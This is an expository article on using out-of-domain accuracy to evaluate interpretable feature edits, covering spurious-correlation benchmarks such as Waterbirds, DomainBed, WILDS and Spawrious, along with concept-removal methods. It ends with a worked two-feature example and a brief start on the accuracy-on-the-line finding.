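# Domain generalisation tasks as a test of interpretable feature edits

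## What is tested when an edited model is run on a new domain?

Domain generalisation is the task of training a model on data from some sources so that it performs well on data from a source it was not trained on. An interpretable feature edit removes or suppresses a feature in a model because a person or a language model has interpreted the feature and judged it irrelevant to the task. Researchers use domain generalisation to check these edits. For example, if a classifier relied on gender to predict professions, an edit that removes gender should improve its performance on biographies in which gender and profession are no longer correlated.

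### A bird classifier that looks at the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset, now a standard example, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that in the training images 95% of waterbirds stood against water and 95% of landbirds against land. They then trained an image network to tell the two kinds of bird apart, using ordinary training. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was only 60.0%, because it had learned the background along with the bird.

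*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports the same weakness. It repeated the ordinary training and got 74.9% on the worst combination, which fell to 33.4% when the training images included no birds on mismatched backgrounds. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model with no training on these birds, reached 70.6% when told to ignore the background. Some of its errors may come from birds that are hard to classify on any background.

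Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, put the vocabulary in precise form. A domain $d$ is a distribution $p_d(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$; in practice it is one hospital, one camera location or one drawing style. Behind each image lie core factors $c$ (the bird) and non-core factors $n$ (the background), and a domain factorises as

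$$p_d(x,y,c,n)=p(y\mid c)\;p(x\mid c,n)\;p_d(c,n).$$

The two terms without a subscript are the same in every domain: the label depends only on the bird, and bird and background combine into a picture in the same way. The last term, which is how often each bird appears with each background, varies between domains. A distribution shift is a difference of this kind between training and test data. A core feature, such as the shape of the bill, is part of what the task is about and should predict the label in every domain. A spurious feature, such as the lake, predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the task, so its link to the label can change.

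In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on fresh data from the training distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different one. Ordinary training looks after the former only. Its name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$ over the $N$ pooled training examples:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

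This average does not distinguish core factors, such as a bird's bill, from non-core ones, such as a lake in the background. Zhang and colleagues add that gradient descent, the usual way to minimise it, tends to favour strong and simple correlations. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that associated rulers with malignancy because rulers appeared more often in training photographs of malignant lesions. They would prefer a model that gives the same prediction whenever the core factors stay fixed, even if the non-core factors change. An edit is meant to bring an already trained model closer to this behaviour.

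Sagawa and colleagues used a constructed shift: they chose which bird went on which background. A natural shift is already in the data, as when a model trained on one hospital's X-rays is tested on another hospital's.

### Ways to act on an explanation

An explanation-guided correction is any change to a model guided by an explanation of its predictions. The simplest is to delete an input or a concept, which a user can do directly if the classifier works from words or from scores for named concepts. In a deep network the feature usually has no entry of its own, so the user has to remove a unit or a direction from the internal activations. A third method is to mark explanations that people disapprove of, such as attribution that falls on background pixels, and retrain the model with a penalty on such explanations. Deletion and removal are edits, but penalised retraining is not, since it may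 change every weight in the model.

Edits come down to a few operations. Let $a(x)$ be the activation of a feature on input $x$, a number that measures how strongly the feature is present. Ablation sets it to a constant, so that it no longer carries information about the input:

- zero-ablation: $a(x)\to 0$
- mean-ablation: $a(x)\to \bar a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a(x_i)$

The choice between setting a unit to zero and setting it to its mean matters when the unit's value is normally far from zero. Setting it to zero gives the later layers inputs they rarely receive, so the measured effect includes their response to unusual inputs as well as the loss of the feature. Setting it to its mean keeps the usual level and removes only the variation. For a feature that is off on most inputs, zero is already the usual level.

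When the feature is a direction rather than a unit, the operation is projection. For an activation vector $h$ and a unit vector $v$,

$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v.$$

Since $v\cdot v=1$, the edited vector satisfies $v\cdot h'=0$ on every input, and no later layer can read anything off that direction.

### Attribution maps, concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

Before anyone can remove a feature, they have to find it. An attribution map scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by its relevance to the output. The simplest version is a gradient. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) writes it as $\partial h_k(x)/\partial x_{a,b}$, which is how much the score $h_k$ for class $k$ changes with a small change in the pixel at $(a,b)$. If the map is bright over a lake in the picture, that suggests the network uses the lake. But each map covers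 only one picture, so a person has to look at many maps to draw a conclusion about the whole class. The map also doesn't identify which concept the bright pixels represent.

To build a concept vector, Kim and colleagues start with a named concept, such as "striped", and collect examples of it along with random examples. They run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to separate the activations in one layer. The concept vector $v$ is the normal to the classifier's decision boundary. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is the derivative of the class score along $v$, that is $\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v$, where $f(x)$ is the layer's activation and $h_k$ here maps that activation to the class score. Because even a randomly chosen set of images yields a vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random examples, and discard concepts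 whose results aren't consistent across runs. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that vectors for one concept can also be inconsistent between layers, entangled with those of other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

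$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x),$$

where $x$ is now the activation vector. Each unit vector $v_i$, with its activation $f_i(x)$, is a latent; on any one input most of the $f_i(x)$ are zero. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, everything in $x$ that the sum fails to reproduce. To read a latent, Marks and colleagues looked at the passages of text that activated it most and at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. To find the latents that mattered to a classifier, they estimated the indirect effect of each one,

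$$m(x\mid \mathrm{do}(f_i=0))-m(x),$$

the change in a measure $m$ of the model's output when $f_i$ goes to zero by intervention. (Here $x$ is the input text again.)

Zeroing latent $j$ subtracts $f_j(x)v_j$ from the activation but leaves the error term $\epsilon(x)$ unchanged, so any information in the error survives the edit. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error made up 1–15% of the variance. Part of this error is predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear map to predict the error vector from the activation, using SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models. They could predict about half of it, with a range of 15% to 72% between SAEs, and they infer that there are large linear subspaces which the SAE mostly fails to learn. If gender sits partly in such a subspace, the classifier could still recover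 it from $\epsilon(x)$ after an experimenter zeroes every gender latent. Removing the error as well doesn't solve the problem, because Marks and colleagues severely disrupted the model when they removed it from the residual stream, the main channel that carries activations from layer to layer.

### From a gain in accuracy to a conclusion

The argument behind the test has four steps:

1. From an explanation, someone concludes that the model uses a feature S.
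2. A judge reads S and decides that it is irrelevant to the task.
3. An edit removes S.
4. The edited model is more accurate than the original on data where S no longer predicts the label.

If the edited model is more accurate on the new domain, the experimenter infers that the feature was interpreted correctly and that removing it worked. This test is useful because out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's impression of whether an explanation looks plausible. To judge the size of a gain, experimenters use the unedited classifier, trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), as the lower reference point. The upper one is an oracle, a classifier trained on data in which the spurious feature does not predict the label. For a profession classifier, Marks and colleagues trained the oracle on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

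A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the explanation behind the edit was correct. The edit can raise accuracy by luck, for example by removing a different spurious feature that nobody had interpreted. When accuracy doesn't rise, the score alone doesn't show why. The explanation or the judge may be wrong, the edit may remove S only partly or remove other features with it, or the test data may not penalise the use of S.

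Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found direct evidence that explanations can be wrong. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they trained classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs after planting a signal (a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) in one class. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to clean images, and they kept models whose predictions moved to the planted class more than 85% of the time. Attribution maps and concept vectors could pick up the tag and the stripes when the experimenter knew what to look for. They did worse on the blur, and no method conclusively detected reliance on an unknown signal. Attribution maps also raised false alarms about models that did not use the signal. In a study with 200 participants, those who were not warned about the signal could not detect the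 reliance with any of the methods. An edit based on a false alarm removes something the model never used, so there is no reason to expect it to improve performance on a new domain.

Even if the explanation is right, whether a signal is spurious is still, as Adebayo and colleagues put it, a matter for domain expertise. The judge decides whether the signal is part of the task, but the test measures whether its link to the label holds up. A signal can be outside the task and still predict the label well. For example, waterbirds live near water, so a lake in an ordinary photograph is good evidence of one, and deleting that signal can reduce accuracy wherever the link holds. Marks and colleagues argue that unintended signals are a problem because they are unintended, not because they predict too weakly. That seems a fair reason to remove them, but the removal can improve accuracy on the test only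 where the link has changed.

Removal is harder than the formula for projection suggests, because someone has to supply $v$. The usual source is a probe, a classifier trained to predict the concept from the activations. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that when concept and label are correlated in a way that affects the examples nearest the boundary, the probe puts weight on task features even if the concept's own features would give it 100% accuracy. A small calculation shows the harm. Let the representation have two coordinates, $m$ for profession and $p$ for gender, and let a fair classifier use only the sign of $m$. The ideal gender direction is $(0,1)$, but the probe comes out slanted at $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$. After projection the profession coordinate is

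$$m'=0.64\,m-0.48\,p.$$

Two people with the same profession score $m=1$, one with $p=1$ and the other with $p=2$, now get $0.16$ and $-0.32$, which puts them in different classes. The edit has made a fair classifier depend on gender. Kumar and colleagues point out that the resulting drop in accuracy can be mistaken for evidence that the classifier was using gender before the edit.

A single projection may also fail to remove a concept completely. *Null It Out* (2020) reports that new classifiers can often still recover the concept afterwards, since several directions carry part of it, so its method repeats the projection with a new probe each time. Kumar and colleagues show that each round shrinks the representation, and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in it. Similarly, *SAEBench* (2025) notes that zeroing SAE latents fully removes a concept's influence only if the experimenter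 has found every latent that represents it.

Removing even a perfect $v$ does damage if the task needs a direction that overlaps with it. For a unit task direction $u$ with $u\cdot v=\rho$, *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the squared length left after projection as $1-\rho^2$, so an overlap of 0.6 leaves 64%. A different linear map can remove $v$ and keep $u$ intact, but it must stretch some other direction by at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 1.25 at an overlap of 0.6 and 3.2 at 0.95. *LEACE* (2023) shows that the orthogonal projection above is generally not the least distorting way to erase a concept linearly. This geometry does not determine how much accuracy the model loses, because that depends on what the later layers do with the edited vector.

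If S still predicts the label in the test data, a successful edit can lower accuracy and look like damage. The choice of average can also hide a classifier's reliance on S, as the bird images show. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their test set but then weighted the four groups by their share of the training data. A classifier that used only the background would score about 95% on that average, compared with 50% on a plain average over the same images. One of their ERM models, stopped after one pass through the training data, had an average accuracy of 93.8% but only 6.7% on its worst group. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by combining label and spurious feature. This requires someone to know S and label it in the test set, which is easy for pasted backgrounds and much harder for a natural shift. Testing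 on a new source of data doesn't guarantee that a classifier relying on S will score worse. If doctors at a second clinic also tend to lay a ruler beside suspicious lesions, a classifier that looks for rulers can do well there, even though the clinic is a new domain.

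## How do the benchmarks measure performance on shifted data?

Researchers use three kinds of benchmark to test models on shifted data. Multi-domain suites such as DomainBed hold out one source of images, for example sketches, and measure accuracy on it. WILDS does the same with shifts that arise in real use, such as a move to a new hospital. In Waterbirds, CelebA and Spawrious, the label correlates with one known irrelevant feature during training, and the score depends on images that break the correlation. The choice of benchmark matters when testing an interpretable feature edit, because accuracy on a new domain can change for many reasons besides the removal of the feature.

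### DomainBed and its hidden domains

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a software testbed for comparing domain generalisation methods under equal conditions. It covers seven image datasets, five of which have become the usual set. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. VLCS combines four collections of photographs. OfficeHome shows 65 kinds of object as art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. TerraIncognita contains camera-trap pictures of animals, with each camera location as a domain. DomainNet is a larger collection of images in different styles. The other two datasets are rotated and coloured versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

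The procedure is called leave-one-domain-out. On PACS it works like this:

1. Hide one domain, say Sketch.
2. Split every domain 80/20. The larger part is for training or, in the hidden domain, for the final test. The smaller part is for choosing between models.
3. Draw 20 random settings of the hyperparameters (choices such as the learning rate, which training does not learn by itself). With each setting, train one network on the pooled data from the other three domains.
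4. Choose one of the 20 networks by a fixed rule.
5. Measure its accuracy on the hidden domain.
6. Repeat with each of the other domains hidden, and average the results.

If $f_{-d}$ is the network chosen with domain $d$ hidden, and there are $D$ domains, the score is

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\mathrm{acc}_d(f_{-d}).$$

On PACS, ERM's accuracy was 88.1% on art, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches, for a score of 85.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the entire study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

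The study compared empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with eight specialised methods. CORAL, for example, trains the network to produce features with the same mean and covariance in every training domain, while invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. None of the specialised methods helped much. Averaged over the seven datasets, the best of them, CORAL, scored 67.2%, compared with 67.0% for ERM. No method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the study's three rules for choosing a network.

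Their ERM also beat the published results of earlier specialised methods, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspect this is due to the larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and they acknowledge that some competing methods might overtake ERM with similar improvements.

DomainBed uses data augmentation, randomly cropping and flipping the training images, shifting their colours, and turning 10% of them grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this as a kind of feature removal, because it makes the network less sensitive to whatever the alterations change. The ERM baseline has therefore learned to depend less on colour before anyone interprets its features. Removing a colour feature from this baseline may improve it only a little, while the same edit could look much more effective on a network trained without augmentation.

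### Choosing a network without target data

In step 4, the experimenter has to choose among 20 networks without access to the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for doing this. Training-domain validation picks the network with the best accuracy on the smaller splits of the training domains, which assumes that the test domain is similar to them. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each training domain in turn, finds the hyperparameters that do best on average on the held-out domains, and retrains on all the training domains. Test-domain validation picks the network that does best on a sample from the test domain. They call this last rule "oracle" selection, which is unrelated to the oracle classifier of the previous section. They do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark, because no data from the test domain is supposed to be available.

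The rule can change the result completely. In Coloured MNIST, a network has to tell low digits from high ones, and the digits are red or green. In the version that Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, used, colour goes with the label at rates of 90% and 80% in the two training domains and only 10% in the test domain. A network that relies on colour looks good on validation data from the training domains and then fails. DomainBed's average accuracies on its own Coloured MNIST were:

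| Rule for choosing the network | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM looks no better than ordinary training when its hyperparameters are chosen by training-domain validation, but it is almost 12 points ahead when they are chosen by test-domain validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters.

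Feature edits face the same problem because the experimenter must choose which layer to edit, how many features to remove, and how strongly to suppress them. If the experimenter makes these choices using the target data, part of any gain comes from that selection. On TerraIncognita, ERM rose from 47.2% to 52.7% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz kept the training method the same but chose the network on the test cameras instead of the training cameras. A five-point gain there from an edit tuned on the test cameras is therefore no larger than the gain ERM gets from selection alone.

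### Has anyone beaten ordinary training since 2020?

Researchers still use these datasets in 2026, and some report gains over ERM. Behnam and Wang start from the idea that different causal relations between features, label and domain call for different conditions on what the network learns. Their method measures how badly the data violate each of three such conditions and mostly enforces the one that fits best. They first tested it on a frozen ResNet-18 network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, training only a few layers on top. On PACS it scored 64.3% against 62.2% for ERM, on VLCS 78.7% against 74.3%, and on OfficeHome 59.6% against 56.5%.

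When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network instead, with Photo as the hidden PACS domain, their method lost its advantage. It reached 95.0%, against 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM, over three runs each. They suggest that photographs resemble ImageNet, so the pretrained network is already close to its ceiling. This is plausible, but the method led by only 0.8 points on photographs even with the frozen network. Its largest lead on PACS was on sketches, at 40.5% against 37.6%, so full training with Sketch hidden would be a harder test. Behnam and Wang also chose the strength of their penalty by accuracy on the test domain, and ERM has no penalty to tune. For these reasons, the paper is weak evidence against the 2020 finding.

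Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, delete individual weights from the network without interpreting them. They favour weights that training would change in opposite directions on different domains. They report that a network with about 40% of its weights deleted is more accurate on hidden domains than the full network, across the five usual datasets. If this result holds up, removing parts of a network can improve out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy even when nobody knows what those parts did, so a gain after an interpretable edit should be compared with the effect of uninterpreted removals of similar size.

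### Pretraining and the unseen domain

A network may have been trained on images from a held-out domain during pretraining. For example, a network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on many photographs, even if the benchmark holds out the Photo domain. The problem is larger for models such as CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions from the web, because the web also contains sketches, paintings and cartoons.

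Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested how much CLIP's performance on renditions, such as drawings, depends on having trained on them. They sorted images from LAION, a large web collection, into about 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP on natural images only and cleaned the standard test sets so that each contained a single kind of image. They report relative accuracy, where a value below 1 means that CLIP did worse without renditions in training. This was around 1.0 or higher on natural test sets but about 0.4 on most rendition test sets. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to drawings therefore came from having trained on drawings. Teterwak and colleagues take up the same issue for domain generalisation methods in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*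 (2024).

Comparing an edited model with its unedited original is still valid despite this overlap, since both had the same pretraining. But if the original already handles sketches well because it learned from millions of them, removing a photographic feature can't improve its performance as much. A small gain in that case is poor evidence about how the edit would work in a domain that is new to the model.

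### WILDS and the new hospital

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted that the usual datasets were realistic, because someone who wants to classify cartoons can collect and label some. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a better task. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of shifts from real applications, includes such a task.

The dataset is Camelyon17-WILDS. Its images are small patches of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients, and the task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. The underlying slides come from a medical challenge with five hospitals. The original challenge did not test for distribution shift, because its training and test sets both contained slides from all five. WILDS uses the 50 slides on which tumours had been marked and separates the hospitals. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how closely OOD accuracy follows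 in-distribution (ID) accuracy, gives the sizes:

| Set | Patches | Slides | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 302,436 | 30 | 3 |
| ID test | 33,560 | the same 30 | the same 3 |
| OOD test | 85,054 | 10 | 1 other |

Half the patches in each set contain tumour, and the score is average accuracy. The OOD test set is effectively smaller than its 85,054 patches suggest, because they all come from ten slides at one hospital. Patches from one slide share the same tissue and preparation, so an edit that happens to suit two or three slides could shift the score noticeably.

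Camelyon17 has labels for tumour and hospital, but not for what makes the hospitals' images look different. Suppose an experimenter interprets a feature as "dark stain", removes it, and finds that accuracy rises at the new hospital. Stain might be the reason, but the hospitals could also differ in their scanners or patients, and the edit may have affected the model's response to those. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, cite chest X-ray classifiers that relied on physical features of the scanner and failed at other hospitals. Without labels for scanner or stain, the experimenter can't tell from accuracy alone which explanation is right.

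The spurious link may also hold on the new data, as with the rulers at the second clinic. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) point this out for another WILDS dataset, made up of satellite images. The mix of labels differs between African and non-African regions, so a model could learn to predict the label from the region. The test images were taken some years later, but nothing reverses the link between region and label.

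### Waterbirds and CelebA: counting by group

Waterbirds avoids this problem because its makers know the background of every image. The table below gives the group sizes from *ExMap* (2024). The accuracies are hypothetical and show what successfully removing the background might look like.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy before edit | Accuracy after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
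| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99% | 92% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 80% | 92% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 60% | 90% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 95% | 90% |
| **Average, weighted by training images** | | | **96.9%** | **91.5%** |
| **Average over test images** | | | **86.8%** | **91.6%** |
| **Worst group** | | | **60%** | **90%** |

Before the edit, the average weighted by training images is

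$$\frac{3498(0.99)+184(0.80)+56(0.60)+1057(0.95)}{4795}=0.969.$$

Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images, so a 40% error rate on them hardly affects the weighted average accuracy. After the edit, the background no longer helps the classifier in the two large groups, so the weighted average falls by more than five points, while worst-group accuracy rises by 30 points.

CelebA applies the same idea to photographs of celebrities. The label is whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on its worst group, blond men. The test set contains only 180 images of blond men, according to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), so the 95% margin of error around 41.1%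 is about seven points in each direction. Comparing two models on the same 180 images narrows the uncertainty somewhat, but without repeated runs, a gain of two or three points is still weak evidence of a real improvement.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the loss of the worst group rather than the average loss, a method called group DRO:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

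where $\hat P_g$ is the training data of group $g$. With standard settings this did nothing for CelebA, where worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. The network had fitted almost every training image, so the training loss was close to zero in all groups and there was nothing left to rebalance. When they added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevented the perfect fit, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% and average accuracy slipped only to 93.5%. Group DRO needs the group of every training image but no interpretation of the network. Anyone who has those labels can therefore get a large gain without a feature edit.

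Waterbirds also has the problem of choosing a model, in a milder form, because its validation set has the same balanced backgrounds as its test set. Of the 1,199 validation images, 133 (11%) show waterbirds on land, compared with 1.2% in training. An experimenter who tunes on this set has therefore already seen what the shifted data look like. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier in practice, where the validation set would usually be as skewed as the training set.

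Good worst-group accuracy doesn't show that the spurious feature has gone from the network. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes a method that retrains only the final layer. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 72.86% to 92.55%, although the earlier layers, including any that detect the background, didn't change. Worst-group accuracy measures how much the predictions depend on the background, so a claim that an edit has erased the background from the activations needs a separate test.

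### Spawrious: reversing the background

Waterbirds and CelebA test on the same kinds of combination that appear in training, only in different proportions. Lynch and colleagues wanted a test with combinations that the classifier had never seen. They used an image generator to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, and they discarded pictures in which a captioning model did not find a dog. In one of the hard versions, the backgrounds are:

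| Breed | Usual background in training | Background in test |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle |

Each breed has its usual background in 97% of the images in one training domain and 87% in the other. The remaining images show a beach. In the test images, every breed appears against a background that was paired with another breed in training. A classifier that relied only on backgrounds would get every test image wrong, so plain accuracy is enough and Lynch and colleagues don't use worst-group accuracy.

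An ERM-trained ResNet-50 scored 71.3% on this version, although every method tested scored 98–99% on data like the training data. Its errors followed the backgrounds; for example, it mistook bulldogs on mountains for dachshunds. In other versions, two breeds share two backgrounds in training, and the other two breeds share another two. The test swaps the pairs of backgrounds. ERM scored 58.7% on the hardest of these versions.

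Specialised methods did better here than on DomainBed. Averaged over all six versions, CORAL scored 77.5% and ERM 70.2%, even though Lynch and colleagues chose the networks on training-domain data. This suggests that the tie between ERM and other methods on DomainBed depends on the datasets, and that training methods can differ in accuracy when the test reverses one strong correlation. The gap may be overstated, however, because Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels based on ERM's performance, which may have selected combinations that are especially bad for ERM.

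### Do these benchmarks agree with each other?

If benchmarks with spurious features all measured the same thing, a method that does well on one should do well on the others. Bell and colleagues found that this is often false. They compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a set of objects in varied contexts. They then proposed three criteria for a valid benchmark:

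- **ERM failure:** an ERM-trained model does clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task. They train one model by ERM and another with extra weight on small groups, which discourages it from using the correlation. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

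$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

A high $K$ means the worst group does much better once the model has less reason to use the correlation. If $K$ is near zero, the group may be difficult for some other reason.

The first criterion in the table is the standard deviation in accuracy across groups, and the second is the standard deviation in accuracy across methods. The third measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows.

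| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | all |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | all |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | all |
| Citybirds (birds on urban or rural scenes) | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | all |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | all |
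| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | all |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | all |
| Animals vs. Plants (from Asia or Europe) | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | first two |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | first two |
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | none |

Bell and colleagues built Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants themselves as checks. They designed Citybirds as a copy of Waterbirds with different backgrounds, and it got the same $K$, as expected. In Animals vs. Plants, the continent is hard to see in the images, so a model can't easily exploit it. Some passing and failing scores are close, however. On discriminative power, Animals vs. Plants passes with 2.96, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.16. CelebA meets all three criteria, but Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should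 use it for benchmarking, because its binary gender labels, assigned by an outside annotator, reinforce views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

$K$ is useful before a feature-editing experiment starts. If discouraging a model from using the feature hardly helps the worst group, then removing the feature from inside the model probably won't help much, and a lack of improvement would be weak evidence about the quality of the edit. But $K$ can only be computed when someone has labelled the feature, as Bell and colleagues note, and the same is true of the other two criteria.

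This requirement largely determines which benchmarks can show the effect of removing one named feature. DomainBed's natural image sets and WILDS label the domain but rarely the spurious feature. Waterbirds, CelebA and Spawrious label the spurious feature on every image, and Bias in Bios, the biography dataset used for the profession classifier, labels gender in every biography. With these labels, an experimenter can check whether the gain comes from the groups where the feature had misled the model, and whether accuracy drops where the feature had helped.

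## When should removing a spurious feature raise accuracy?

Removing a spurious feature raises accuracy on a new domain only if the feature predicts the label there less reliably than whatever the edited model uses instead. A small example shows the point at which removing the feature neither raises nor lowers accuracy.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds using two features, each with two possible values. Half the birds are waterbirds. The core feature, bill shape, points to the correct label 80% of the time in every domain. The spurious feature, the background, points to the correct label 95% of the time in training and with probability $q$ in the new domain. Among birds of one kind, bill and background are independent. The training data then contain four kinds of case:

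| Bill points to | Background points to | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| correct label | correct label | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% |
| correct label | wrong label | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% |
| wrong label | correct label | 0.20 × 0.95 = 19% |
| wrong label | wrong label | 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% |

The choice between the two features matters only when they disagree, which happens in 23% of training cases. The background is right in most of these (19% of all training cases), so the most accurate classifier on the training distribution always follows the background. Its accuracy is 95% there and $q$ in the new domain.

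To see what an edit does, write each feature as +1 when it points to "waterbird" and −1 when it points to "landbird". The best training-set classifier predicts the sign of

$$\log\frac{0.80}{0.20}\,c+\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,s\;\approx\;1.39\,c+2.94\,s,$$

where $c$ is the bill and $s$ the background. The background has the larger weight and always decides. Its average over the training data is zero, so zero-ablation and mean-ablation both set $s=0$. What remains is $1.39\,c$, and the edited classifier follows the bill. It scores 80% in every domain, so the gain from the edit is

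$$0.8-q.$$

Removal helps only if $q$ is below 0.8. If the edit also damages the bill feature, so that it is right only 70% of the time, the gain falls to $0.7-q$, and removal helps only if $q$ is below 0.7.

| $q$ in the new domain | Unedited | Clean edit | Clumsy edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 80% (−10) | 70% (−20) |
| 0.75 | 75% | 80% (+5) | 70% (−5) |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% (+30) | 70% (+20) |
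| 0.05 | 5% | 80% (+75) | 70% (+65) |

At $q=0.9$ both edits lower accuracy, even though the background is spurious and the clean edit removes it perfectly. At $q=0.75$ the clean edit raises accuracy and the clumsy edit lowers it. At $q=0.05$ even the clumsy edit raises accuracy by 65 points, so a large gain on strongly reversed data is weak evidence that an edit left the core feature intact.

The training data don't determine $q$. In the example, they would look the same if the background were the stable feature and the bill the unstable one. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a paper on correcting models that rely on spurious features, cites a general result that two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature is stable. Identifying the stable feature therefore requires outside knowledge, such as group labels or a judgement about what the task involves.

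Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on $q$. It is 0% for the unedited classifier in any domain that contains birds whose background points to the wrong label, and 80% after the clean edit.

### Why better models usually do better on shifted data too

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large image networks, and plotted each model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy against its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. On many datasets the points lay close to a rising line. The fit was best after a probit transform, which converts an accuracy into the matching point on a standard normal curve, stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. This pattern seems to leave little room for improving OOD accuracy by removing spurious features.

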